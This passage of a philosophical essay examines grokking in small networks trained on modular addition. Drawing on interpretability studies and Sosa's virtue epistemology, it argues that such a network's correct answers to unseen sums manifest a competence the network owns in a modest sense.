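Any two weights that add up to 2 fit this example. Starting from −1 and 1, the model reaches roughly 0 and 2 within about ten steps. It now fits its training data but would give 10 for 3 + 5. From here, only weight decay has much effect. Over a few hundred steps, it moves the weights to about 1 and 1, which still fit the example and have a smaller sum of squares (2 instead of 4). The model now gives 8 for 3 + 5.

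Musat proved that larger networks behave similarly when the learning rate and weight decay are very small. Once a network fits its training data, the loss maintains that fit while weight decay moves the network towards smaller weights that fit equally well.

Weight decay helps only if the right rule needs smaller weights than the alternatives. The example 1 + 1 = 2 fits both addition and the rule "double the second number". If doubling had been the right rule, the model would have learned it after ten steps, and weight decay would then have made the model lose it.

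*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) argues that the algorithm for modular addition is more efficient than memorization when there are enough training examples. A mechanism is efficient, in the paper's sense, if it produces large logits from small weights. As the training set grows, memorization becomes less efficient but the algorithm does not, so above some critical number of examples weight decay gradually shifts the network towards the algorithm. The shift is delayed because the network learns the algorithm more slowly than it memorizes.

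To test this, Varma and colleagues trained some networks on random answers, which they could only memorize, and others on so much data that they used almost nothing but the algorithm. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew, and the others did not. The theory also led to two predictions that the team then confirmed:

- A network that has learned to add should lose the ability if it continues training on a small enough part of the table. Its held-out accuracy did collapse, at about the same training set size for every strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues call this "ungrokking".
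- Near the critical size, memory and algorithm might settle into a lasting mixture. Of 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended this way. One of them levelled off at 83% held-out accuracy.

The theory cannot be the whole explanation, because it depends on weight decay, and networks can generalize late without weight decay. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, observed delayed generalization in a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent and no regularization. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) reaches the same conclusion in a simplified model. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent itself mildly favors efficient solutions, and that weight decay adds to this effect.

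Later work has tried to predict how long the delay lasts. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, derive a formula for training with weight decay:

delay ∝ (1/*γ*) log(*V*₁/*V*₂),

where *V*₁ is the sum of squared weights when the network has memorized its examples, *V*₂ is the sum after it generalizes, and *γ* is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. Doubling the weight decay should halve the delay, and in their 293 runs it roughly did. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, found a weaker effect across 384 training configurations. There, doubling the weight decay cut the time to generalization by about 36%, while doubling the training data cut it by about 75%. Kataria used networks without attention and counted from the start of training, which may account for some of the difference. Researchers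 haven't settled on one explanation of the delay. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (2026) lists five proposals, of which competition between memory and a more efficient circuit is one.

### One circuit, not two

Two studies from 2026 suggest that the shift from memorized answers to the algorithm is less clear-cut than a competition between separate parts of the network, in which one shuts down as the other takes over.

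He et al. tracked a two-layer network as it learned addition modulo 23 from 75% of the addition table. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all the frequencies. During memorization, all the frequencies grow at different speeds, producing what He et al. call a "perturbed Fourier solution". So the memorizing network already contains the components the algorithm uses, mixed with many it doesn't need. In the next stage, the strongest frequency in each neuron keeps growing while weight decay removes the rest, and the held-out loss drops sharply. After about step 10,000, weight decay dominates and held-out accuracy slowly rises towards 100%.

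The weights in Nanda and colleagues' network were already shrinking during circuit formation, while those in He and colleagues' network kept growing during the first stage of generalization. In both accounts, weight decay removes what the algorithm doesn't need.

In *Where Grokking Happens*, Yang (2026) studied where in the network this change happens, using transformers with two blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer. The networks trained on 30% of the sums modulo 47. Yang compared two versions of the network from each of 12 runs, the last one that had memorized the training pairs but did badly on the rest and the first one that generalized reliably. To measure how much each part of the network contributed, Yang switched parts off in every possible combination and averaged the difference each part made. This average is the part's Shapley value, a standard way to divide a joint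 result among contributors.

Yang found that attention contributed more than the MLP layers to the memorized answers in all 12 runs, before the networks generalized. This contradicts Kai Hidajat, Solden Stoll and Joseph An's prediction that MLP layers memorize first. They also predicted that attention takes over when the network generalizes. At that point in Yang's runs, the embedding, attention and MLP layers all became more useful on held-out pairs, by similar amounts (0.99, 1.01 and 0.85 bits per pair, after subtracting the change in control networks that never generalized). Attention was already moving both inputs to the right place before generalization began.

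The form in which the parts carried information changed most. In the first attention layer, waves related to five frequencies accounted for 67–92% of the gain, depending on what Yang substituted for the switched-off parts. Yang concludes that the network recodes an existing circuit rather than switching from one module to another. The networks were small, but the prediction of a simple switch failed in every run, which is strong evidence against it.

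### Credit while both contribute

If 55 + 71 is one of the training pairs, the network outputs a memorized answer of 13 around epoch 1,400, and by epoch 14,000 it computes 13 with the algorithm. Its reliability on this sum stays the same throughout.

The difficult cases come in between, when memory and the algorithm both raise the logit for 13. We can remove each contribution separately and check whether 13 still has the highest logit. If it does without the algorithm but not without memory, the answer depends on memory, and in the opposite case it depends on the algorithm.

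Sometimes 13 will still get the highest score if we remove either memory or the algorithm alone. The answer is then overdetermined. We shouldn't deny the algorithm credit just because the network would have been right without it, since the same argument applies to memory, and nothing would then get credit for an answer that was no accident. Greco's account has this problem if we take it literally, because it requires an ability to be a necessary part of what caused the success. Turri's notion of manifestation handles the case better. If two brackets hold up a shelf and either would be enough, the shelf's staying up manifests the strength of both. Likewise, the overdetermined answer manifests both memory and an ability to add, because both raise the score of 13.

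It can also happen that neither is enough alone. Suppose the three leading candidates have these scores:

| Source of the score | 13 | 29 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 5 | 0 | 6 |
| Algorithm | 5 | 6 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 6 |

For 55 + 71, memory alone would output 40 and the algorithm alone would output 29, but together they output the correct answer, 13. "Partial credit" is the right description here because the answer manifests a joint ability of the whole network rather than an ability to add 55 and 71, a sum the algorithm alone would get wrong.

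A single number for each contribution would hide whether memory and the algorithm are each enough alone or are both needed. If we count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, each has a Shapley value of ½ in both cases. We need to know what happens when each is removed separately.

Nanda and colleagues' curves are averages, so we can't tell from them how many training pairs are overdetermined at, say, epoch 5,000. Researchers could count them by checking each pair. The count would matter for longer in networks like Varma and colleagues' mixed ones, because the mixture can last.

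If Yang and He et al. are right, "memory" and "algorithm" refer to two components of the network's output, and the same neurons may produce both. We can still divide credit between them, just as we can tell which skill a good throw manifests even though people use the same hand to write and to throw. But we can't decide which component deserves the credit by pointing to the neurons that were active.

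### Networks that store false answers

When memorization and the algorithm give the same answer for a training pair, researchers need an ablation to tell them apart. They can make the answers differ by putting false answers in the training set. If a network learning addition modulo 113 trains on 55 + 71 = 40, memorization will push the output toward 40 and the algorithm will push it toward 13.

In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer networks on half of an addition table, with 35% of the training answers false. Without weight decay, the networks learned nearly all the training answers, including the false ones, and still got nearly every held-out sum right. They had learned the rule from the true examples and memorized the false answers.

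Some neurons had weights concentrated at one frequency, as the algorithm requires, while others had weights spread over many. When Doshi and colleagues removed the neurons with the most spread-out weights first, the network stopped giving the false answers it had memorized and still did well on held-out sums. When they removed the most concentrated ones first, the network lost the ability to add but still gave the false answers.

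After the network had learned both the rule and the false answers, weight decay caused its training accuracy to drop suddenly from 100% to about 65%. The other 35% were the pairs with false answers, for which the network now gave the true ones. This is especially good evidence of competence on training pairs. The network had seen these sums thousands of times, always with the wrong answer, so its right answers can't have come from memory.

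*Probability-Signature Dynamics* shows how much depends on the strength of weight decay. With 10% false answers, the networks behaved in four different ways:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | learns all the training answers, fails on held-out sums |
| 0.0001 | learns the rule and keeps the false answers |
| 0.0005 | learns the rule and forgets the false answers |
| 0.001 | fails to learn |

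These networks needed some weight decay to generalize, but Doshi and colleagues' networks did not, so whether weight decay is necessary seems to depend on how the network is designed and trained.

Networks don't always keep the rule and the memorized answers in separate neurons. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained ReLU networks on half the table for addition modulo 113, with up to 80% of the training answers false. At 80%, the training set had about 1,280 true examples and 5,100 false ones. The networks did badly on held-out sums, but when Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights, accuracy on those sums rose to nearly 100%. Sorting whole neurons into two groups worked less well, because the same neurons carried both the rule and the false answers.

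The unfiltered network as a whole seems to lack the competence to add, though it contains the basis for it. On Sosa's account, a skilled archer whose elbow somebody keeps jogging still has the skill and is merely in poor shape or a bad situation. But the interference in Liu and Lu's network comes from its own weights and affects it whenever it answers, so the network is more like an archer with a permanent tremor that spoils most shots. That archer is no longer a good shot, however well the arm would work without the tremor. Nanda and colleagues' network also seems to have only the basis for the competence late in circuit formation, when its algorithm is nearly complete but most held-out answers are still wrong.

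In Doshi and colleagues' networks without weight decay, by contrast, the stored false answers interfere only with particular pairs. The networks still deserve credit for the other sums, just as a person who can add but has learned one sum wrongly deserves credit for the rest.

### Whether the ability has to come late

The delay before generalization adds nothing to these networks' competence, though it made them famous. Nanda and colleagues' network generalizes without a delay when trained on 60% of the addition table. If one network learns the algorithm at once and another learns it after 8,000 epochs of relying on memory, the same process eventually produces both networks' answers, so both deserve the same credit.

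The delay between fitting the training pairs and learning the rule is valuable only as evidence. Because of it, researchers can compare a memorizing version of the network with the one that adds, which they couldn't do if the network learned the rule while fitting the pairs.

### Whether the ability has to be learned

Gromov's paper gives formulas for weights that make a network perform modular addition without any training. As in the hand-built network in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, each neuron's output phase is the sum of its two random input phases, but Gromov's neurons square their input. The right answer's score grows in proportion to the number of neurons, while the leftover terms grow only with roughly its square root, so a wide enough network gets every entry in the addition table right.

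Trained networks reach nearly the same solution, with phases that approximately obey Gromov's rule. They need fewer neurons for the same accuracy because training arranges the phases so that the leftovers cancel better than they would with random phases. The formulas also extend to related tasks. For example, replacing *a* and *b* with *a*² and *b*² in the input waves gives a network that computes *a*² + *b*².

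A sufficiently wide network with these weights meets the conditions of success, breadth and manifestation, because it gets every sum right using a procedure that covers all of them. It has never seen an example, so none of its answers can be memorized. Whether Gromov deserves some of the credit is a question about ownership and doesn't affect whether the network can add.

If a computer filled a network with random weights and, by an enormous fluke, they exactly matched those of Nanda and colleagues' trained network, the two networks would give the same answers, produce them in the same way, and fail in the same way when damaged. If a competence is a disposition with a basis in the performer, as Sosa holds, both networks would have the same competence. The random network would be lucky to have its algorithm, but Sosa allows that a performer can be lucky to have a skill and still perform aptly.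 Chance also plays some part in ordinary training. A study by He and colleagues showed that, in a simplified network, a neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it ends up with.

A network can be competent even if its random numbers formed the right algorithm by luck. Chance explains why it has the algorithm, but the algorithm explains why its answers are right. A network whose random numbers instead formed a table of 12,769 separate correct answers would not be competent. Its answer to 55 + 71 would be right by luck, and so would every other answer, since nothing in the table connects them.

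Someone who thinks history matters could object that the random network has no task. Sosa describes a competence as a disposition to succeed when one tries, and training at least gives a network something like an aim, which is to match the answers in its training set. The objector could ask why, without that history, 13 should count as a success rather than just an output.

The false-label experiments show that training is a poor source for this standard. Doshi and colleagues trained networks to give false answers to 35% of their training pairs, so the networks' true answers to those pairs were errors by the standard of their training. We count those answers as successes because we are judging them as addition, and we can judge the random network's answers the same way. The objection may still be a reason not to call the random network an agent that tries to add, but it would apply similarly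 to the trained network.

History does affect how we find out about a competence. Held-out pairs are those that played no part in training, so high accuracy on them rules out stored answers in a trained network. In the random network, no pair played a part in training, so accuracy alone couldn't show whether the network had an algorithm or a table of stored answers that arose by chance, and we would have to examine the weights.

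Having once learned to add does not make a network's later correct answers successes through competence. Varma and colleagues' ungrokked networks had once added perfectly. After further training on a small part of the addition table, they still answered those training pairs correctly, but they now relied mainly on memory.

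## The argument that this is the clearest case of competence

Suppose that 40 + 90 was one of the pairs that Nanda and colleagues' network never saw in training. The ordinary sum is 130, and the finished network outputs the correct remainder, 17. A held-out pair makes a better test case than 55 + 71 because no stored answer could have helped. The argument that the network deserves credit for this answer, and that no learned system offers a clearer case, goes as follows:

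1. Success: the answer, 17, is correct.
2. Breadth: the network has a standing disposition, based in its weights, to give the correct remainder for any two numbers from 0 to 112.
3. Manifestation: the answer is correct through the exercise of that disposition, and not by chance or from memory.
4. An answer that meets these three conditions is creditable to the network, provided that the competence is the network's own.
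5. No other learned system meets the three conditions as visibly.
6. So, with the same proviso, this network is the clearest known case of a learned system that succeeds through competence.

"Visibly" refers to the evidence. The claim is that people can check the conditions better in this network than in other systems, even if some of those systems are more competent. A chess program may be far better at chess than this network is at sums, but nobody can trace one of its moves back to a method as fully as researchers can trace the network's answer of 17.

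For held-out pairs, the network's accuracy and the replacement tests support the success and manifestation premises. A critic could reasonably attack the other two premises, because the range in the breadth premise is small and the comparative claim depends on which other cases are considered.

### Two accounts of what the network understands

Philosophers have already used this network as a central example of understanding, though not of creditable success. Beckmann and Queloz take understanding something to be a matter of seeing connections, and they distinguish three kinds of understanding in networks. In conceptual understanding, a network connects different appearances of one thing, such as a photograph of the Golden Gate Bridge and a description of it. In state-of-the-world understanding, it connects things with facts about them, such as Marie Curie with the fact that she was a physicist.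 In the highest kind, "principled understanding", the network stops relying on memorized facts and uses a compact procedure that yields all of them.

Beckmann and Queloz think the addition network has principled understanding. They compare its circuit with the conditions that epistemologists have proposed for understanding why something is so:

- Truth: the circuit relies on the angle-addition identities, which are theorems.
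- Unification: one principle covers all the sums.
- Compression: a single circuit replaces the memorized cases.
- Grasp: the network gets sums right that it has never seen.
- Justification: the method has a wide scope, the network uses it consistently, and weight decay favours simplicity.

The appeal to weight decay is the weakest item on the list. Researchers chose to use weight decay, and Gromov and Doshi et al. trained networks without it that still learned a general method. The circuit is simple, but that isn't good evidence that the network was pursuing simplicity.

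Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, proposes a thinner notion that requires nothing like human psychology. A system has "systematic understanding" of some property of a target if it meets four criteria:

1. It contains an adequate internal model of some aspect of the target.
2. The model tracks the property without memorizing it.
3. Fixed "bridge principles" connect the terms of the model to those of the target.
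4. The system can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

For the addition network, the property is which remainder is correct for each pair of numbers. The bridge principles give each number its own input symbol, assign outputs to remainders, and make the highest-scoring output the answer. Freeborn counts these as part of the system. This is reasonable because the same weights would carry out a different operation if someone reassigned the symbols.

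Freeborn also proposes two tests for memorization. The first is robustness, which requires a prediction to stay correct when features irrelevant to it change. For example, replacing 40 + 90 with 41 + 89 changes both inputs but not the remainder. The second is compression, which requires what the system has learned to have a description that doesn't grow in proportion to the number of training examples.

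The compression test would give a badly wrong result if we measured file size. At four bytes per weight, the network takes up about 900 kilobytes, while a table of all 12,769 answers would fit into about 11. But the network has the same number of weights before and after it learns to add, so we can't use that number to judge what it has learned. Varma and colleagues came closer to the right measurement when they found that only memorizing networks needed larger weights as the training set grew.

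Freeborn trained a two-block transformer on 60% of the addition table modulo 113. It generalized only after a long delay, although Nanda and colleagues' network had generalized at once with that much data. Once it had generalized, the waves in its logits were concentrated at a few frequencies. Freeborn concludes that the model is "correct for the right kind of reason", and says that modular addition provides "the clearest illustration" of a passage from memorization to systematic understanding.

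### What credit adds to understanding

A system can understand something and still give a wrong answer. *Machine understanding*, by Chen, Grimm and colleagues, describes two hypothetical programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP uses a table of observations and gets 83% of the test cases right. EQUATION uses a Newtonian formula that ignores air resistance and gets 76% right. If understanding depends on what is inside a system, EQUATION may understand falling objects better, although it makes more mistakes. Even then, it can't be credited with success in the 24% of cases it gets wrong.

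A system that understands a task deserves credit for a particular answer only if the answer is correct, and correct because the system used what it understands. Freeborn's fourth criterion requires only that the system *can* use its model. A network could meet that criterion and still answer some training pairs from memory.

Freeborn's phrase about the right kind of reason comes close to describing manifestation, but the evidence for it is a measurement of the finished network's logits. The manifestation premise is therefore supported more by the ablations and replacement tests than by the two philosophical accounts.

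Credit requires less than understanding why a method works. Freeborn's *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning* compares three students of arithmetic. One memorizes individual sums, another knows how to line up the digits and carry, and a third can also derive the carrying procedure from the place-value system. The addition network resembles the second student. It applies the angle-addition identities, but nobody has found anything in it that amounts to a reason why they hold.

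Someone who thinks understanding requires such reasons could reject Beckmann and Queloz's conclusion and still accept the argument about competence. A student who carries correctly deserves credit for getting the sum right, even without knowing why carrying works. The argument about competence is therefore easier to defend than the claim about understanding.

### Rivals for the title

A pocket calculator meets the three conditions better than the network does, so if we leave ownership aside, it is the clearer case of success through competence. An eight-digit calculator can add about five quadrillion different pairs of whole numbers without the sum getting too long for the display. Anyone with the circuit diagram can follow how it carries from one digit to the next.

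The claim for the network has to be limited to learned systems, because engineers know how a calculator works before they build it, so nobody has to find out whether it adds or has stored the sums. The same network design, trained on the same examples, can memorize them or learn the rule, and researchers have to find out which it did.

Othello-GPT is a stronger competing example. This language model learned to continue transcripts of Othello, a board game in which a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. The model never saw a board or the rules, yet it almost always proposes legal moves. Beckmann and Queloz report that it did so even after its developers withheld from training every game that began with one opening move, about a quarter of the possible games.

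Researchers found a representation of the board inside the model. They could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with error rates as low as 1.7%. When they changed this internal board, the model switched to moves that were legal on the changed board. Freeborn notes that the intervention worked even for boards that no legal game could produce.

Othello-GPT is much stronger than the addition network on breadth, since the number of possible games is enormous. It is weaker on success because it sometimes outputs an illegal move, and because legal moves are easier to guess. At the start of a game, 4 of the 60 empty squares are legal moves, so a random guess succeeds about 7% of the time, compared with less than 1% for addition modulo 113.

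The gap matters most for manifestation. The interventions are good evidence that the internal board affects the model's moves. But according to Beckmann and Queloz, the model seems to rely on the board less towards the end of a game, and it also uses rules of thumb, such as favouring edge squares late on. The internal board may therefore contribute little to a particular legal move. In the replacement tests on the addition network, the results matched the algorithm's on every held-out pair.

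Induction heads have a simpler job. They are attention heads that help a language model continue a repeated sequence. When "Michael Jordan" appears in a text, a head in an earlier layer marks "Jordan" as the word that followed "Michael". When "Michael" comes up again, the induction head finds that mark and copies "Jordan". The same mechanism works for any words, including random sequences, so it does well on breadth.

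Beckmann and Queloz deny that this mechanism amounts to principled understanding, because it doesn't embody a principle that connects facts, but that doesn't stop it from counting as a competence. It is harder to call its output a success, because the copied word is right only if the text repeats itself, and the second "Michael" might be Michael Faraday. Even when "Jordan" is right, the word was already in the text, so the mechanism is closer to repeating an answer than to working one out. How it works is clear in the small model where researchers discovered it, but the evidence from large models is mainly about behaviour.

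A less famous candidate is the model Freeborn fitted to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. It arrived at an eccentricity of 0.096 for the planet's orbit, close to the modern value of 0.093. But Freeborn had built elliptical orbits into the model, whereas the addition network had no circles built into it, and Freeborn acknowledges that one might ask how much credit belongs to the hand-built part.

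The other candidate is a set of small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. Gross and colleagues used an explanation of these networks to prove that they are highly accurate, which nobody has done for the whole addition network. Someone who values proofs more than interventions could reasonably prefer this case.

The addition network still seems to be a clearer case of competence than the other small networks, because researchers have done more to distinguish its method from memorization. They have compared the same network before and after it learned to add, and they have trained similar networks on false answers and found that the networks gave the true ones. But the difference is modest, and it could disappear if someone studied one of the other networks as thoroughly.

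### How narrow the competence is

The network accepts only the numbers from 0 to 112, so nobody can test it on 113 + 5. It also has no input for the modulus, so nobody can test it on 55 + 71 modulo 100.

The network can't add ordinary whole numbers either. For 6,441 of the 12,769 pairs, the ordinary sum is less than 113 and so equals the remainder, which means the network's output happens to be correct for ordinary addition too. For the other 6,328 pairs, the ordinary sum is 113 or more, which the network can't output.

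A person who can work out 40 + 90 modulo 113 can nearly always do it modulo 114 too, by subtracting 114 instead of 113. The network has no such step to adjust. Its modulus determines where every number sits on every circle, so changing the modulus would mean moving all of them. The breadth premise is therefore true only if it describes the competence as addition modulo 113, since "modular addition" is too broad and "arithmetic" is broader still. Freeborn likewise says that nothing in the case suggests a general grasp of arithmetic.

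The natural reply is that a competence can be narrow. A cashier who can give change only in euros is still good at that, and deserves credit for getting it right. Sosa ties every competence to a range of conditions and sets no minimum size for that range.

Taken alone, this reply counts too many things as competence. Someone who can answer only 55 + 71 also has a narrow disposition to succeed, and so does a table of the 3,830 or so training answers. We can exclude both by requiring a learned competence to cover cases whose answers the learner never received. The table covers none of these cases, except reversed pairs if it ignores the order of the inputs. The network covers nearly all the held-out pairs, which outnumber its training pairs by more than two to one.

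By this standard, the size of the domain matters less than how far the competence extends beyond the examples, though a small domain makes the competence less useful.

### Other operations

The same design doesn't learn every operation equally well. Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97. They recorded the smallest share of the table from which a network learned to generalize within 300,000 steps:

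| Operation modulo 97 | Share of the table needed |
|---|---|
| *a* + *b*, (*a* + *b*)², (*a* + *b*)³ | 30% or less |
| 2*a* − *b*, 2*a* + 3*b* | 40% |
| 2*a* + *b*, *ab* + *b* | 50% |
| *a*² + *ab* + *b*² | 80% |
| *a*³ + *ab* | 90% |
| *a*³ + *ab*² + *b* | did not generalize even with 90% |

Power and colleagues' networks also failed to learn the polynomial in the last row. Powers of *a* + *b* were easy to learn even when they looked complicated, presumably because a network can add first and then relabel the result. Furuta and colleagues found no small set of dominant frequencies in the embedding for *a*² + *ab* + *b*², which isn't a power of *a* + *b*.

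A missing pattern doesn't prove that a network has no method, since Nguyen found clear waves in multiplication networks after reordering the numbers. But where no network generalizes, a better analysis would not reveal any competence. The results also show that credit has to go to particular trained networks. One transformer's ability to add modulo 113 is no reason to credit transformers in general with competence in modular arithmetic.

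A network can learn more than one operation, though. Furuta and colleagues gave their transformers an extra input symbol for the operation and trained them on addition, subtraction and multiplication together. A single network learned all three, although 30% of each table was no longer enough training data. So the standard network is narrow partly because it was trained on only one operation.

Furuta and colleagues also tested whether what a network learns from one operation helps with another. They took the attention and MLP layers from a network that had learned addition, froze their weights, and trained only a new embedding and new output weights on multiplication. With a small training set, the network learned multiplication faster than one trained from scratch. Transfer from multiplication to addition also helped. We would expect this if both operations combine angles in the same way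 but differ in where they place the numbers. In line with this, freezing the embedding from addition made multiplication harder to learn.

The transferred layers are good evidence that part of the competence is reusable, but the finished addition network needs further training to reuse it. Failed transfers are harder to interpret. When Furuta and colleagues froze the layers from a network that had learned subtraction, a new network built on them had trouble learning even subtraction. The layers had already worked for subtraction, so the failure can't mean that they lacked a suitable method.

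### Crystallized and fluid understanding

Psychologists distinguish crystallized intelligence, the use of acquired knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problems. Beckmann and Queloz apply this distinction to understanding. The addition network has only crystallized understanding, because its circuit stays fixed once training ends.

As a test of fluid understanding, they point to the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of coloured-grid puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. The addition network couldn't attempt anything similar even with numbers. It takes in two numbers at a time, so you can't show it a few sums modulo 114 and ask it to continue.

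Beckmann and Queloz argue that a fixed procedure can still be a form of understanding, and the point is even stronger for competence. An archer who can no longer learn new techniques still deserves credit for hitting the target with the old ones. If we required fluid ability for credit, we would have to deny it to much skilled human work.

Training finds a rule from examples, which looks more like fluid ability. But this took thousands of weight updates under a procedure that the researchers designed and ran, and that procedure isn't part of the trained network. The network produces the answer 17 using only its finished weights, whereas if finding the rule manifests an ability, that ability belongs to the network and the training procedure together.

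### Is it the network or the task that is clear?

A simple task doesn't guarantee a clear case of competence. This matters because a critic could accept the argument so far and still say that the case looks clear only because modular addition is so simple. At epoch 2,000, Nanda and colleagues' network had mostly memorized its training pairs from the same addition table. Zhong and colleagues trained modular addition networks whose embeddings had no clear circles, and Liu and Lu's networks mixed the rule with false answers in the same neurons.

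Furuta and colleagues trained transformers on both *a* + *b* and *a*² + *ab* + *b*². The networks showed a few sharp frequencies for the first task but not for the second, so the clarity of the addition case also depends on the task.

Modular addition has a finite table and one correct answer for each pair, so the premises about success and breadth are easy to check for any network given the task. We can see manifestation in this particular network because it came to depend on five frequencies, and because researchers spent years working out how it uses them.

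Freeborn gives a similar explanation of why the network found one method for the whole table. Networks can usually fit their training data with a patchwork of separate solutions, and once the data fit, the training loss doesn't push them towards a single method. To find one, they generally need some pressure towards simplicity and a domain with a simple regularity that they can represent. Freeborn suggests that giving each number its own symbol may also help.

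Freeborn treats modular arithmetic as a "model organism", a case that researchers choose because it isolates something clearly, not because it is typical. Biologists choose fruit flies for similar reasons, and a fly's genes are no less real for being easier to study. Likewise, if the answer 17 manifests a competence, the simplicity of the task doesn't make it less creditable.

Modular addition is also harder in one respect than it looks, because pairs with the same answer need not initially resemble each other. Freeborn points out that 10 + 5 and 1 + 2 both give 3 modulo 12, although the two pairs of symbols are nothing alike. A network that recognizes cats may get a new photograph right because the photograph closely resembles ones in its training set, and it can be difficult to say whether this is a general ability or something nearer to recall. A network that gets held-out sums right cannot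 rely on such resemblance. It must have learned which pairs belong together, which requires something close to the rule itself.

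## Whether the credit belongs to the network

On this argument, the network deserves credit for its answer of 17 only if the competence is its own. Ownership in the modest sense requires the basis of the competence to be inside the network, and the demanding sense also requires the network to be an agent that acts for reasons. Critics can object that the credit belongs to the designers, that a thing without aims or beliefs can't earn credit, or that the network's outputs are about numbers only because people read them that way.

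### The designers' share

Researchers chose the task, supplied about 3,830 correct answers, set the weight decay and decided when to stop. Perhaps they deserve the credit for the network's sums, much as Lackey's passerby deserves most of the credit for Morris's belief about the Sears Tower.

Unlike Morris, who learned where the tower was from a passerby, the network was never given the answer to 40 + 90. The researchers' program had calculated that answer to test the network, but the researchers did not use it in training. If that program had listed 18 by mistake, the network would still have output 17, and the researchers would have marked it wrong.

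The designers didn't supply the method the networks use to add. Their choices can influence it, since Zhong and colleagues' networks used the "pizza" algorithm when attention was fixed. But nobody fixed the attention to produce that algorithm, because nobody had described it yet. Nanda and colleagues likewise had to work out Fourier multiplication from the trained weights. The designers' knowledge of addition explains why the training answers were right, and their settings help explain why the network generalized, but neither contains the procedure the network uses to add 40 and 90 modulo 113 and get 17.

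A teacher who sets exercises, marks them and decides how long the class practises deserves credit for what the pupils learn, but not for a new sum that a pupil does at home. Most teachers also demonstrate a method, so they deserve some credit that the network's designers don't. On the other hand, pupils contribute to their own learning by paying attention and checking their work, whereas an optimizer that people wrote made every change to the network's weights. That is a reason to give the designers more of the credit for the learning, but not for the new sums that the trained network solves.

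The pocket calculator is a better example for the critic. Its engineer knew how to carry digits and built a circuit that does it, so the engineer's knowledge helps explain why each answer is right. But the circuit does the adding, and it would keep working if the engineer forgot all arithmetic. Crediting the engineer with designing a reliable adder doesn't reduce the calculator's credit for producing the sum.

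Like the calculator, the network whose weights Gromov set by formula owns its competence in the modest sense, because the basis of that competence is inside it, even though Gromov knew the method first. The trained network would therefore own its competence even if someone had put the algorithm into it. The fact that nobody did only weakens the designers' claim to a share of the credit for a particular sum.

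In Marshall's interview *The Virtue Epistemologists* (2016), Sosa quotes a remark of Aristotle's that fits this case. A person can say something grammatical by chance or under someone else's supervision, but is proficient only if they speak from their own knowledge of grammar. Engineers call the network's kind of training "supervised learning" because every example comes with its correct answer. After training, the network isn't given the answer to 40 + 90 and computes 17 using a procedure in its own weights.

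### Success without an intention

A critic could say that 17 is merely an output and can't be a success or a failure, because the network, unlike an archer who wants to hit the target, doesn't want anything.

Sosa's account doesn't require a performer to want or intend anything. In *Telic Virtue Epistemology*, Sosa explains that an aim can be a matter of function. Our perceptual systems aim to represent our surroundings accurately, though not because they intend to. In *Functional belief and judgmental belief*, Nolfi (2017) gives two more examples. A heartbeat aims to pump blood, and a thermostat's switching aims to control the temperature. The heart's aim comes from biology and the thermostat's from human design.

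The network could also get a function from design, since researchers made it to produce remainders. That is enough for Sosa's purposes, but it makes the standard of success depend on what people wanted. Training might provide a function that depends less on people. Animals have hearts today because pumping blood kept earlier animals alive, and this is commonly used to explain why a heart's function is to pump rather than to make a thumping noise. Similarly, the network's weights have their current values largely because earlier changes to them made right answers more likely.

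One difficulty with this is that those changes depended only on the training pairs, and 40 + 90 wasn't one of them. If the network's function is just to match its training answers, then the answer 17 neither fulfils that function nor fails to.

I think the best reply is to look at how the weights made the training answers more probable. This morning's heartbeat played no part in evolution, but it is still part of the heart's function because it does what earlier heartbeats did to keep animals alive. The network's circles lowered the training loss by adding angles and scoring candidates, and they add angles and score candidates in the same way for 40 + 90. On this view, the function belongs primarily to the algorithm. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, which stored false answers, one group of neurons would have the function of adding and another the function of reproducing stored answers.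 Training alone wouldn't determine which function sets the standard for the whole network, so we would have to rely on the task people judge it by.

The function doesn't have to be worthwhile. Schechter points out in *Aiming at Aptness* that Sosa's scheme evaluates how well a performance attains its aim but doesn't evaluate the aim, so even an assassin's shot can be apt. Schechter regards this as a gap in a theory of knowledge, because representing the world correctly is a better aim than making the third-largest ball of twine in the area. The gap doesn't matter for the network, because its answers can be apt even if nobody has any use for sums modulo 113.

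But a functional aim brings only a limited kind of credit. Nolfi explains that to evaluate a heartbeat or a thermostat is to evaluate a mechanism, and that it would be inappropriate to blame a thermostat for malfunctioning. The network can have credit in the sense Riggs calls attributability, but it doesn't deserve praise. Nolfi doubts that human beliefs divide usefully into functional and intentional ones. Even if beliefs lie on a spectrum between the two, the network's outputs are close to the heartbeat's end.

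Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives a different reason for denying that such a network is an agent. The philosopher Fred Dretske proposed criteria for agency that supervised networks meet, because they learn to produce outputs selectively in response to inputs. Butlin argues that agency takes more than this. He counts reinforcement learning systems as agents because they learn from rewards and can exploit the effects of their outputs on what they encounter next. The addition network's answer to one sum has no effect on which sum comes next, so by Butlin's standard the network isn't an agent and doesn't own its competence in the demanding sense.

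### Credit without knowledge

Since Sosa identifies knowledge with apt belief, a network without beliefs has no knowledge, however well it adds. A defender of the network can accept this and still call its answers apt, because an archer's shot can be apt without being a belief.

Whether the network really has no beliefs depends on what counts as one. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, adapted five definitions of knowledge from philosophy to language models:

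| Basis of the definition | A model knows a statement if |
|---|---|
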